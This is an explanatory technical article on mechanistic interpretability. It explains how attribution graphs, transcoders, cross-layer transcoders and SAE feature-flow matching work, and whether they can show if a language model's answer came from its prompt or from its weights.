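# Attribution graphs of feature flow in transformers, and whether they show where an output comes from

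## Transformer layers, features and the two sources of an answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model computed one output from one prompt. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, internal units called features that were active while the model processed those words, and the words the model might produce next. Its edges measure how strongly one node directly raised or lowered another. Attribution graphs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour.

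People would like an attribution graph to show where an answer came from. A model that answers a question about a document may take the answer from the document or produce it from its weights, the numbers set during training that stay fixed afterwards. The two answers can look identical. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) starts with an airline chatbot that promises a customer 90 days to claim a bereavement fare under a rule that never existed, an example based on a real case in which Air Canada was liable. If the airline had known that the answer did not come from its policy documents, it could have checked the answer against them. Whether a graph can show this depends on what its nodes and edges measure, which in turn depends on how a transformer works.

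### One token through one layer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part, also called an MLP, and both work by addition. Lightly simplified from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the update at layer $l$ and token position $t$ is

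$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

where $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads. The vector at any position is therefore the sum of the token's original embedding and everything that earlier components have added to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. Attribution depends on this additivity, because one can take a sum apart again and assign each term to the component that produced it.

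Attention moves information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues showed that each head does this with two separable pieces of machinery. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") compares the current position with the earlier ones and sets a weight for each, which fixes how much the head reads from there. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") fixes what the head carries over from a position once it reads there. Written out, the head's output at position $i$ is

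$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

with the attention pattern $A$ coming from the QK circuit and the product $W_O W_V$ forming the OV circuit. The separation leaves visible traces in small models. A single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", since neither circuit handles all three words together.

Attribution graphs rely on running a model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In a transformer built only from attention, this makes the logits (the raw scores for each candidate next token) a linear function of the input tokens, so each token's contribution to a logit can be calculated directly. However, the calculation doesn't explain why each attention head attended to the positions it did.

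The feedforward layer processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and projects the result back down. Because of the nonlinearity, the layer's output is not simply the sum of what each part of its input would produce alone. Elhage and colleagues mostly left feedforward layers out of their analysis, and called their lack of progress on them "a major weakness of our work".

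*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) follows the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" through GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. It reads the residual stream at intermediate layers by applying the model's own final decoding step, a method known as the logit lens. The probability of "Tokyo" rose from below 1% before one attention block to 25% after it. The two largest heads in that block carried content that decoded to "Yamato" and other Japanese concepts, and to "cities". One of the vectors that the block read from the position of "Japan" already pointed towards "Tokyo". The prompt never mentions Tokyo, so the fact must have come from the weights, but attention delivered it from the position of a word in the prompt. This makes it hard to identify the source of an answer from attention alone.

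### Neurons, features and transcoders

Many neurons in a transformer's feedforward layers respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor nodes for a graph. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) analyzed in very small networks. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them along overlapping directions, and this works because few concepts are present in any one input.

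Superposition may not be the whole story. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that concepts stored along perfectly separate directions also produce polysemantic neurons if those directions do not line up with the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation with the same moral. Take one on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$; if it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore prefers the muddled neuron, with no superposition involved. (Some researchers think the field gave up on neurons too early: Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report neuron circuits as sparse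 as those built from learned features.)

The common response was to change the unit. A feature, in this sense, is a direction or learned unit that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained model that looks for such directions. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation, which drives most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and extracted anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) took the same approach independently.

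An SAE breaks a state of the model into features, but it does not show how a feedforward layer turns one state into the next. Dunefsky and colleagues explain that an SAE feature typically spreads over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so following its effect through the layer can mean tracking an infeasible number of them. Gradients avoid this, but the result holds only for the input measured. For example, they might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt, but not whether English surnames would also activate it.

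Their remedy, the transcoder, imitates the layer itself:

$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ detect features, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ hold what each feature writes to the residual stream. The architecture is that of an SAE; the training target differs. An SAE learns to reproduce its own input, whereas a transcoder receives the input of the feedforward layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output, again with a penalty that keeps most features silent. (A later variant, the cross-layer transcoder, has features that write to all later layers too.)

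With the feedforward layers replaced in this way, the direct influence of a feature $i$ on a feature $i'$ in a later layer, at the same token, becomes a product:

$$z_i \left(d_i \cdot e_{i'}\right)$$

The activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product between what feature $i$ writes ($d_i$) and what feature $i'$ detects ($e_{i'}$) depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. An edge in an attribution graph is essentially the product of the activation and this dot product. If the influence travels through an attention head and the attention pattern is frozen, the product also includes the attention weight, and the OV matrix goes between the two vectors.

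Transcoder features looked no less interpretable than SAE features in a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, a small open research model. Dunefsky and colleagues found 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for an SAE. But interpretability is weak evidence about the model, and a graph of well-labelled features can still be wrong about it. Shi and colleagues note that a network need not use a feature that people find easy to describe. They cite SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but which still scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

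### Which source, and in what sense

When a model completes the prompt "The capital of Japan is", the answer has to come from a parametric source, meaning information that training stored in the weights. The prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of Japan is" adds a contextual source, meaning information supplied in the prompt, which can include retrieved documents. The model will presumably complete both prompts with "Tokyo", and for the second prompt the completion doesn't show which source produced it.

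Brink and colleagues built prompt pairs that avoid this ambiguity. They first checked whether the model could produce each name in a Wikipedia passage without the passage. They deleted every mention of the names it could produce, so that only the weights could supply them, and left the other names in place, so that only the passage could supply them. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters produced roughly half of the names without the passage.

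"Where did this answer come from?" can ask which source caused the model to produce the output (contributive attribution), which text supports the output (corroborative attribution), or which training documents taught the model the fact. The first two terms come from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which used "contributive" only for training documents. A document contributed if a model trained without it would have answered differently. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) extended the term to parts of the prompt, and Brink and colleagues use it for whether an answer came from the prompt or the weights.

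The text that supports a model's answer may not be the text that caused it. If a model is asked for the diameter of the moon, a web page that gives 3,475 kilometres corroborates that answer whether or not the model ever processed the page. Cohen-Wang and colleagues observe that a model may also misread a sentence in its prompt and assert something false. The misread sentence then causes an assertion that no text supports. An attribution graph describes one run of a model whose weights are already fixed. It can therefore help show whether an answer came from the prompt or the weights, which is a question of contributive attribution, but it cannot identify the training documents behind a fact.

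### Two tests from outside the model

Researchers can probe the source of an answer without any graph, by changing what the model sees. One test removes a passage and measures how far the probability of the original response falls. For a response $R$ to a question $Q$ with context $C$, the effect of deleting passage $s$ is

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus s, Q)$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues made this computationally practical for long contexts by deleting random subsets of sentences and fitting a simple linear model to the results. In one example, 32 such deletions were enough to find the two sentences, out of 98, mainly responsible for a response about the weather in Antarctica.

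A large drop shows that the response depended on the passage, but not that the passage contained the fact. Deleting "Japan" from the GPT-2 prompt should also make "Tokyo" much less likely, although the prompt only cued a fact that the weights supplied. A small drop is even harder to interpret. According to Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, it can mean that the passage is irrelevant, that the model already has the same knowledge in its weights, or that another passage contains the same information. Because of this last possibility, they also test whether a passage is sufficient by keeping it and deleting the rest.

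The other test, often called closed-book questioning, is to ask the model the question with no context. Barring a lucky guess, a correct answer shows that the weights can produce it, but not that the model drew on them when it had the passage. Accuracy with the passage supplied does not settle this either, as *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out. How to interpret a failure is more contentious. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) put 1,386 questions to a small model closed-book. The model recovered neither candidate answer on 1,131 of them, got 175 right and gave the misleading wrong answer on 34, and the other 46 were ambiguous. The paper treats the 1,131 as questions whose answers the model does not know, but warns that the test is "a recall proxy, not proof of absent knowledge".

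That caution seems right, because the wording of the question matters. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) first ran its closed-book test with an empty context and an instruction to answer only from that context. The result suggested that nothing was coming from the weights, but it understated what the model had stored, so a second prompt told the model to answer from its own knowledge. The paper then treats near-zero scores under the second prompt as proof that the model has not stored a set of financial figures. That conclusion is plausible for obscure figures, but the low scores don't prove it. Brink and colleagues guard against this problem by asking in three formats and counting a name as known if any of them elicits it.

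If the model stops giving the answer when the passage is removed and also fails the closed-book test, the two results together are good evidence that the answer came from the passage. The tests are least informative when the model passes closed-book and removing the passage changes little, since either source could then have produced the answer. This probably happens more often as models grow. *NanoKnow* (2026) studied a family of small models whose training data is known and found that the larger ones answered more questions closed-book and gained relatively less from a supplied passage.

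### From circuits to graphs of features

Separating two sources that would each yield the same answer requires looking inside the model, and the tools for that come from a different line of work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to a 2020 research programme that described image-recognition networks as features connected into "circuits". Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework brought the approach to transformers. By 2023 researchers were drawing graphs whose nodes were whole components. One much-studied circuit assigned roles to the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and Katz and Belinkov turned the model's full forward pass into an interactive flow graph. However, heads turned out to be as mixed as neurons. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*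 (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, March 2024) replaced heads and neurons with SAE features as the nodes of a causal graph. Kissane and colleagues traced features back through successive attention layers with the attention patterns frozen, but had to stop at every feedforward layer because it is nonlinear. In the same month, June 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues published transcoders, which allowed such a trace to continue through feedforward layers.

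## A physics feature traced through the layers of Gemma 2 2B

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer of a model, so feature 100 at layer 6 has no particular connection to feature 100 at layer 7. To follow a concept through the model, they first have to match features between layers. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) did this by comparing the SAEs' weights, without running the model on any text. They call the resulting chain of features a flow graph.

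The main example comes from Gemma 2 2B, an open model Google released in 2024, whose layers are numbered 0 to 25. The graph starts from a layer-24 feature for particle physics and the Standard Model and works backwards. At each layer, it indicates whether the feature was already present or whether attention or the feedforward layer introduced it. Many researchers expect feedforward layers to store facts, so such a graph might seem to show which parts of an answer came from the weights.

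### The matching rule

A feature found in the residual stream after a layer could have come from the stream before it, the attention output or the feedforward output, and Laptev and colleagues used an SAE for each of these three places. They took the feature's decoder vector $f$ (the direction it writes in) and looked for the most similar decoder vector at each place $P$:

$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \left( f \cdot d_k^{(P)} \right)$$

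Here $d_k^{(P)}$ is the decoder vector of feature $k$ in the SAE at $P$. All the vectors have length 1, so the score is a cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The best match at each place is a candidate predecessor, and the scores together suggest one of four origins.

| Score against the previous residual stream | Score against attention or feedforward output | Suggested origin |
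|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Processed: already present, then modified |
| Low | High | Newborn: created in this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained by this method |

Suppose a feature scores 0.15 against the previous residual stream, 0.10 against the attention output and 0.82 against the feedforward output. Neither the previous stream nor the attention output contains a similar feature, but one feedforward feature points in much the same direction, so the feature counts as newborn in the feedforward layer. If the residual score were 0.75 instead, the feature would count as processed.

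The boundary between "high" and "low" varies by layer, and real cases can be less clear. At layer 7 of the physics graph, a feature for particle physics measurements scored 0.82 against a feedforward feature and only 0.30 against the previous residual stream. These scores are similar to the invented ones, yet Laptev and colleagues classed the feature as processed because of what the matching features seemed to mean. The residual match concerned dark matter experiments and the feedforward match concerned datasets, so they hypothesised that the feedforward layer had added a measurement theme to existing physics content. This is plausible, but it means the classification depends partly on judgement.

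### Back to layer 0

Feature directions change too much between layer 0 and layer 24 to compare the two layers directly, so Laptev and colleagues matched features in each layer to those in the layer before it and linked the matches. Near the end of the model, the traced features concern theoretical physics, with feedforward matches for quantum mechanics and gauge symmetries. At layer 17, the trace includes a feature for gauge bosons, which scored 0.48 against the residual stream and 0.79 against a feedforward feature for gauge theories. The labels mostly concern measurements and experiments between layers 8 and 16, and the detection of dark matter at layer 6. At layer 0, the matched feature's label is about neglect or care in family relationships.

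The last of these seems an implausible ancestor of a particle physics feature. The rule always returns the best match, even when every candidate is poor, and good matches are scarce in the first layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found no match above a cosine of 0.3 in Gemma 2 2B for 82.8% of features between layers 0 and 1, 51.9% between layers 1 and 2, and under 5% in later layers.

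Errors also build up along a chain of matches. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) sampled 100 matches in each of several settings and had a language model judge whether the paired features had similar descriptions. In GPT-2's residual stream, 66.2% of cosine matches between neighbouring layers passed, compared with 5.4% when matches were chained from layer 0 to layer 11. The rates for Gemma 2 2B were lower, at 20.4% for neighbouring layers and 4.4% for the full chain, but there they matched the outputs of feedforward layers, which probably have less in common from one layer to the next than the residual stream does. We can therefore be more confident in a single link of the physics graph than in the whole path.

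### Do matched features affect each other?

Two features can point in similar directions without ever being active together. To check whether matched features were active together, Laptev and colleagues took 250 samples from each of four datasets: general web text, simple children's stories, mathematical text and Python code. At five random tokens per sample, they recorded which of each active residual feature's three matched predecessors were also active. The possible combinations gave eight groups, including "From nowhere" for features with no active predecessor.

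The similarity scores were consistent with these groups. For example, features active alongside only their feedforward match tended to have high feedforward scores and low residual scores. The statistical tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because with so many features even a small difference is significant. Laptev and colleagues compared features that had only an active feedforward match with features that also had an active attention match. The attention scores differed in 100% of the tests, as expected, but the residual scores also differed in 67%, even though neither group had an active residual match. "From nowhere" was also the largest group in the Gemma data.

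A stronger test is to remove a predecessor and see whether the later feature turns off. Laptev and colleagues did this at layers 6, 12 and 18, using five random tokens from each of 35 web texts. For up to 25 features per token and layer, they subtracted the predecessor's contribution (its activation times its decoder vector) and ran the rest of the computation. Removing the best match turned off the later feature far more often than removing one chosen at random from the five best. This comparison is fairly demanding, because the random choice was also a close match and would be the best match one time in five.

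However, the links were far from complete. When a feature had several active predecessors, researchers usually had to remove all of them to turn it off. Even then, the feature was often about as likely to stay active with no matched predecessor as to disappear. Laptev and colleagues took this as a sign that their method misses some causes.

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) measured how many connections between features decoder cosine similarity misses. They searched for triples in which a feature already in the residual stream and a feature in the feedforward output jointly predict a feature after the layer. They then removed the feedforward feature and counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two of its own standard deviations. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, a small research model,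 38,125 triples passed this test. In 88.0% of them, neither earlier feature had a cosine above 0.7 with the target, although the two jointly predicted it. With a cut-off of 0.4, the share was 62.1%.

Matching worked better on a larger model, Gemma 3 4B, where 53.6% of the strong triples fell below 0.7 on both scores, although Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates there. In Pythia, 70.2% of the triples with a feedforward cosine of at least 0.7 had a strong effect. So a high feedforward score is decent evidence that the feedforward layer wrote the feature, but low scores are poor evidence that it didn't.

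One problem with the rule is that it compares decoders with decoders. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that the decoder describes only half of what an SAE feature does, because the feature detects its input through its encoder. The transcoder links described earlier pair one feature's decoder with a later feature's encoder, which comes closer to measuring influence. The difference may matter less than usual in Gemma 2, whose SAE features Liu and Deng found to have closely aligned encoder and decoder vectors.

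Laptev and colleagues also used flow graphs for steering, changing features to push the model's text towards or away from a topic. They chose ten science features, including the layer-24 physics feature, and collected related features from the flow graphs. They then suppressed these features while the model continued a prompt about the biggest problem in theoretical physics, and GPT-4o mini rated each continuation for scientific content and coherence. Suppressing features across several layers removed the topic with less damage to the text than suppressing only the original ten. Amplifying features across layers usually strengthened a topic but could make the text less coherent.

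The steering results are good evidence that the graphs collect features on related subjects. They provide little evidence of where an output comes from, since suppressing physics features would presumably reduce talk of physics whether the model had recalled the material or copied it from a document.

### Where features originate

The mix of feature origins changes with depth. In layers 0 to 5 of Gemma 2 2B, many features had no active predecessor or had one only in the residual stream, and Laptev and colleagues describe this stage as dominated by uncertainty. The mix was fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 on, a growing share of features came from the residual stream alone, while the share from the feedforward layer alone peaked around layer 18, then fell. The researchers suggest that the last layers mostly pass on existing features rather than form new ones.

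That pattern may not hold for other models or other ways of matching. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, matched features in GPT-2 Small by how closely their activations correlated. With a strict threshold of 0.95, more than half of the features were new at each layer, rising to about 80% in later layers. Some features may also look new only because the earlier layer's SAE has no feature for a concept that is present there. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) shows that even changing the random seed alters which features an SAE learns.

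Features from attention were rare in Gemma 2 2B, but Laptev and colleagues warn that the SAEs they trained could be the reason. The published attention SAEs for Gemma used vectors of a different size from the residual stream, which ruled out a direct comparison. Laptev and colleagues therefore trained new ones, and they suspect that the training went poorly. When they repeated the analysis on Llama with another group's SAEs, attention features were common.

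This is a serious gap for tracing where an output comes from, because anything the model takes from earlier in the prompt has to pass through attention. If the attention SAE has no feature for the information an attention head brought in, the matching rule may leave the resulting feature unexplained or attribute it to the feedforward layer.

### From a newborn feature to a stored fact

Earlier research supports reading "newborn in a feedforward layer" as "recalled from the weights". *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) summarises work in which researchers located facts in feedforward layers and edited them there. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) found that feedforward layers were largely responsible for memorisation, though learned attention also contributed. On this reading, the feedforward features that join the physics trace at layers 7 and 17 would be pieces of physics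 that the model learned in training.

But feedforward layers also compute things from the prompt, as in arithmetic. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same sums as symbols, word problems and Python code. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier could usually recover the answer from the residual stream at the last token from layer 19 onwards. A small set of late feedforward neurons did much of the computation in all three formats. When the model solved a sum in one format and failed it in another, Naganna and colleagues copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

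They studied neurons rather than SAE features, but a feature for the answer "73" would presumably look newborn in one of those layers. The model learned how to add during training, but the answer is 73 only because of the numbers in the prompt. A flow graph would show the same origin for this feature as for one that represents a recalled fact.

Simpler combinations raise the same problem. Balcells and colleagues found a layer-2 feature for Estonia in GPT-2 Small that was almost never active unless two layer-1 features were, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. The Estonia feature has no close counterpart in layer 1, but it could just be responding to the word "Estonia" in the text.

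A feedforward layer's output depends on what is already in the residual stream at that position, including what attention has brought from elsewhere in the prompt. Droste and colleagues measured this dependence by removing features from Pythia's residual stream and recording the effect on features in the next feedforward output. In 3,765 of the 4,096 feature pairs they had ranked highest, the feedforward feature changed by at least two standard deviations. They had picked these pairs as likely to interact, so the proportion for ordinary pairs is probably lower.

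The inference fails in the opposite direction too. A feature carried over at layer 24 may hold a fact that the model recalled at layer 7. A feature that arrives through attention may also hold a recalled fact. In GPT-2, for example, attention moved "Tokyo" from the position of "Japan".

The main obstacle is that the links are computed from weights alone, which better SAEs would not change. Suppose a user asks for the mass of the Higgs boson twice, once with an article in the prompt that gives the figure and once without it. The flow graph of the physics feature is identical in both cases, although the model could have copied the figure from the article in the first and must have produced it from its weights in the second. Two features can be linked even if they are never active on the same text.

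Recording which predecessors are active on a given prompt helps a little. Laptev and colleagues found that the same feature often changed groups with the context. A feature whose only active match on one token was an attention match had a 45% chance of having both attention and residual matches active on another. But a predecessor can be active and contribute almost nothing. To measure how much each one contributed to an output, researchers need an attribution graph for that prompt.

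## An acronym built from the words of the prompt

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) presents a method for building attribution graphs and demonstrates it on a made-up abbreviation. The researchers gave a language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have learned its abbreviation in training. Anyone can also see which words the letters come from, which makes the prompt a good first check on whether a graph finds the right source.

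The model, called 18L, is a small research model with 18 layers. Its tokenizer marks capital letters with a special "Caps Lock" token, so the model received a lower-case "n" as input. It produced all three letters of its answer in one step, as the single token "dag", so one graph can cover them.

### A transcoder that writes to many layers

The features in the graph come from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which imitates all the feedforward layers together, whereas an ordinary transcoder imitates only one. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feedforward output of that layer and every later one.

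If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of the features that read from it are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. To estimate the feedforward output at layer $\ell$, the CLT adds up what the features from that layer and all earlier layers write there:

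$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A feature therefore has one encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to.

As with an SAE, training minimises a reconstruction loss plus a sparsity loss. With $y^{\ell}$ for the true feedforward outputs, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2 \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c \,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

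Here $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty, and $c$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off. Because tanh never exceeds 1, making a strongly active feature more active adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the penalty mainly limits how many features are active at once. The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token.

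CLT features write to several layers so that the graph is shorter. With ordinary transcoders, similar features that recur in layer after layer each become a separate node. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". A graph built from ordinary transcoders contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced them all to features at layer 1.

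The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can leave out steps that the model takes. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, but the CLT graph showed none of this. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the CLT reaches the right answer through different steps.

### From the model to a local replacement

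Swapping a model's feedforward layers for the CLT produces a replacement model. Its attention layers work as before. However, each layer's reconstruction error changes what the next layer receives, so the errors build up. With the largest CLT, the replacement for 18L agreed with the original on the most likely next token in only 50% of test cases. (The test was fairly hard, since it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.)

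A replacement that disagrees so often is a poor guide to any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, its feedforward outputs and its normalisation denominators, which are the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to keep its scale under control.
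2. Replace the feedforward layers with the CLT.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the denominators at their recorded values.
4. At each layer and token position, add an error term equal to the true feedforward output minus the CLT's estimate.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same outputs as the original on this prompt, however bad the CLT is, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. The match is therefore no evidence that the features are good, and it doesn't show that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

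### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. It has four types of node.

| Node | What it represents | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The embedding of one token in the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One active feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | The part of a feedforward output that the features miss, at one layer and position | No | Yes |
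| Output | The logit of one candidate next token | Yes | No |

An edge measures the direct effect of a source node $s$ on a target node $t$. For a source feature, it is the feature's activation multiplied by a weight that adds up every direct path between the two nodes:

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{p} e_t \cdot \left(\Pi_p\, d_s\right)$$

Here $d_s$ is what the source writes, $e_t$ is what the target detects, and $\Pi_p$ is the transformation along path $p$. The residual stream leaves the information unchanged, while each attention head multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and attention weight. A path that passes through another feature doesn't count as direct, because that feature has its own node. A CLT feature has several decoder vectors, so the sum also covers each layer it writes to before the target reads the stream.

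Suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 2.0. An attention head at the last position gives "Digital" an attention weight of 0.6. After the OV matrix, what the feature wrote has a dot product of 0.5 with the encoder vector of a later feature that promotes abbreviations starting with D. The edge is

$$2.0 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

If a second head gave "Digital" a weight of 0.2 and its dot product were −0.5, that path would contribute −0.2 and lower the edge to 0.4, but the graph would show only this total.

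This edge depends on the prompt, unlike a link in a flow graph. If "Digital" were not in the text, the feature would presumably be inactive and the edge would disappear.

Freezing is what makes these numbers exact. In the original model, attention weights depend on the contents of the residual stream, so doubling the output of the "Digital" feature might also change how much attention "Digital" receives. The total effect would then be more or less than double. The denominators cause the same problem, because each one depends on the whole vector. When both are frozen, they are just constants, and everything that reaches a feature is a sum of separate contributions. The feature's input before JumpReLU, called its pre-activation, is then

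$$h_t = \sum_{s} E_{s \to t}$$

plus a constant if the encoder has a bias term. For example, a feature might receive 0.6 from "Digital", 0.3 from features that detect an abbreviation and −0.1 from an error node. Its pre-activation is 0.8, and if that is above the threshold, so is its activation.

The sum applies to the pre-activation because it would not hold after JumpReLU. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the same method to diffusion models, notes that the pre-activation is informative even when the feature is inactive, because it still splits exactly into its sources. Dunefsky and colleagues had already shown that a node's attribution equals the sum of its incoming edges if the transcoders make no errors. Error nodes keep the sum exact when the transcoders do make errors.

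In practice, software computes all of a target's incoming edges with one backward pass through the frozen model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain that for an output node the pass starts from the vector the model uses to score the node's token, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. The edges therefore measure what favours "DAG" over an average token and leave out anything that raises all tokens' scores equally.

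### Measuring influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Most matter little, but the size of an edge is not enough to decide which ones to keep. A feature can strongly affect another feature that has no effect on the output, and a word may influence the output only through several intermediate steps.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate each node's influence along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. $A$ itself covers paths of one edge, $A^2$ covers paths of two edges, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

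$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because edges only run forwards through the model.

Suppose "Digital" provides 80% of the input to a feature for the letter D, and this feature provides 50% of the input to "DAG". "Digital" also provides 10% of the input to "DAG" through a direct edge. Its total influence on "DAG" is then $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5$, five times its influence through the direct edge alone.

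The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the outputs, with each output weighted by its probability. It keeps the top nodes that together account for 80% of total influence, then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically cuts nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold, but the graph explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues chose these cut-offs by hand and describe them as arbitrary, but the choice greatly affects the size of the graph. For a similar prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", the pruned graph had 236 nodes with a cut-off of 95%, 55 with the default of 80%, and 27 with 70%.

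Pruning uses influence scores calculated from absolute values, so a node that suppresses "DAG" can rank as highly as one that promotes it. A high score therefore does not mean that a word contributed to the answer, which has to be checked from the signs of the edges. Pruning could also discard a weaker second source, particularly if its influence is spread over many small nodes.

### Grouping the features by hand

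A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To make sense of it, researchers label the features by looking at the texts that activate them most, the output tokens they promote and the other features they connect to. They also combine features with similar roles into groups, which Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes.

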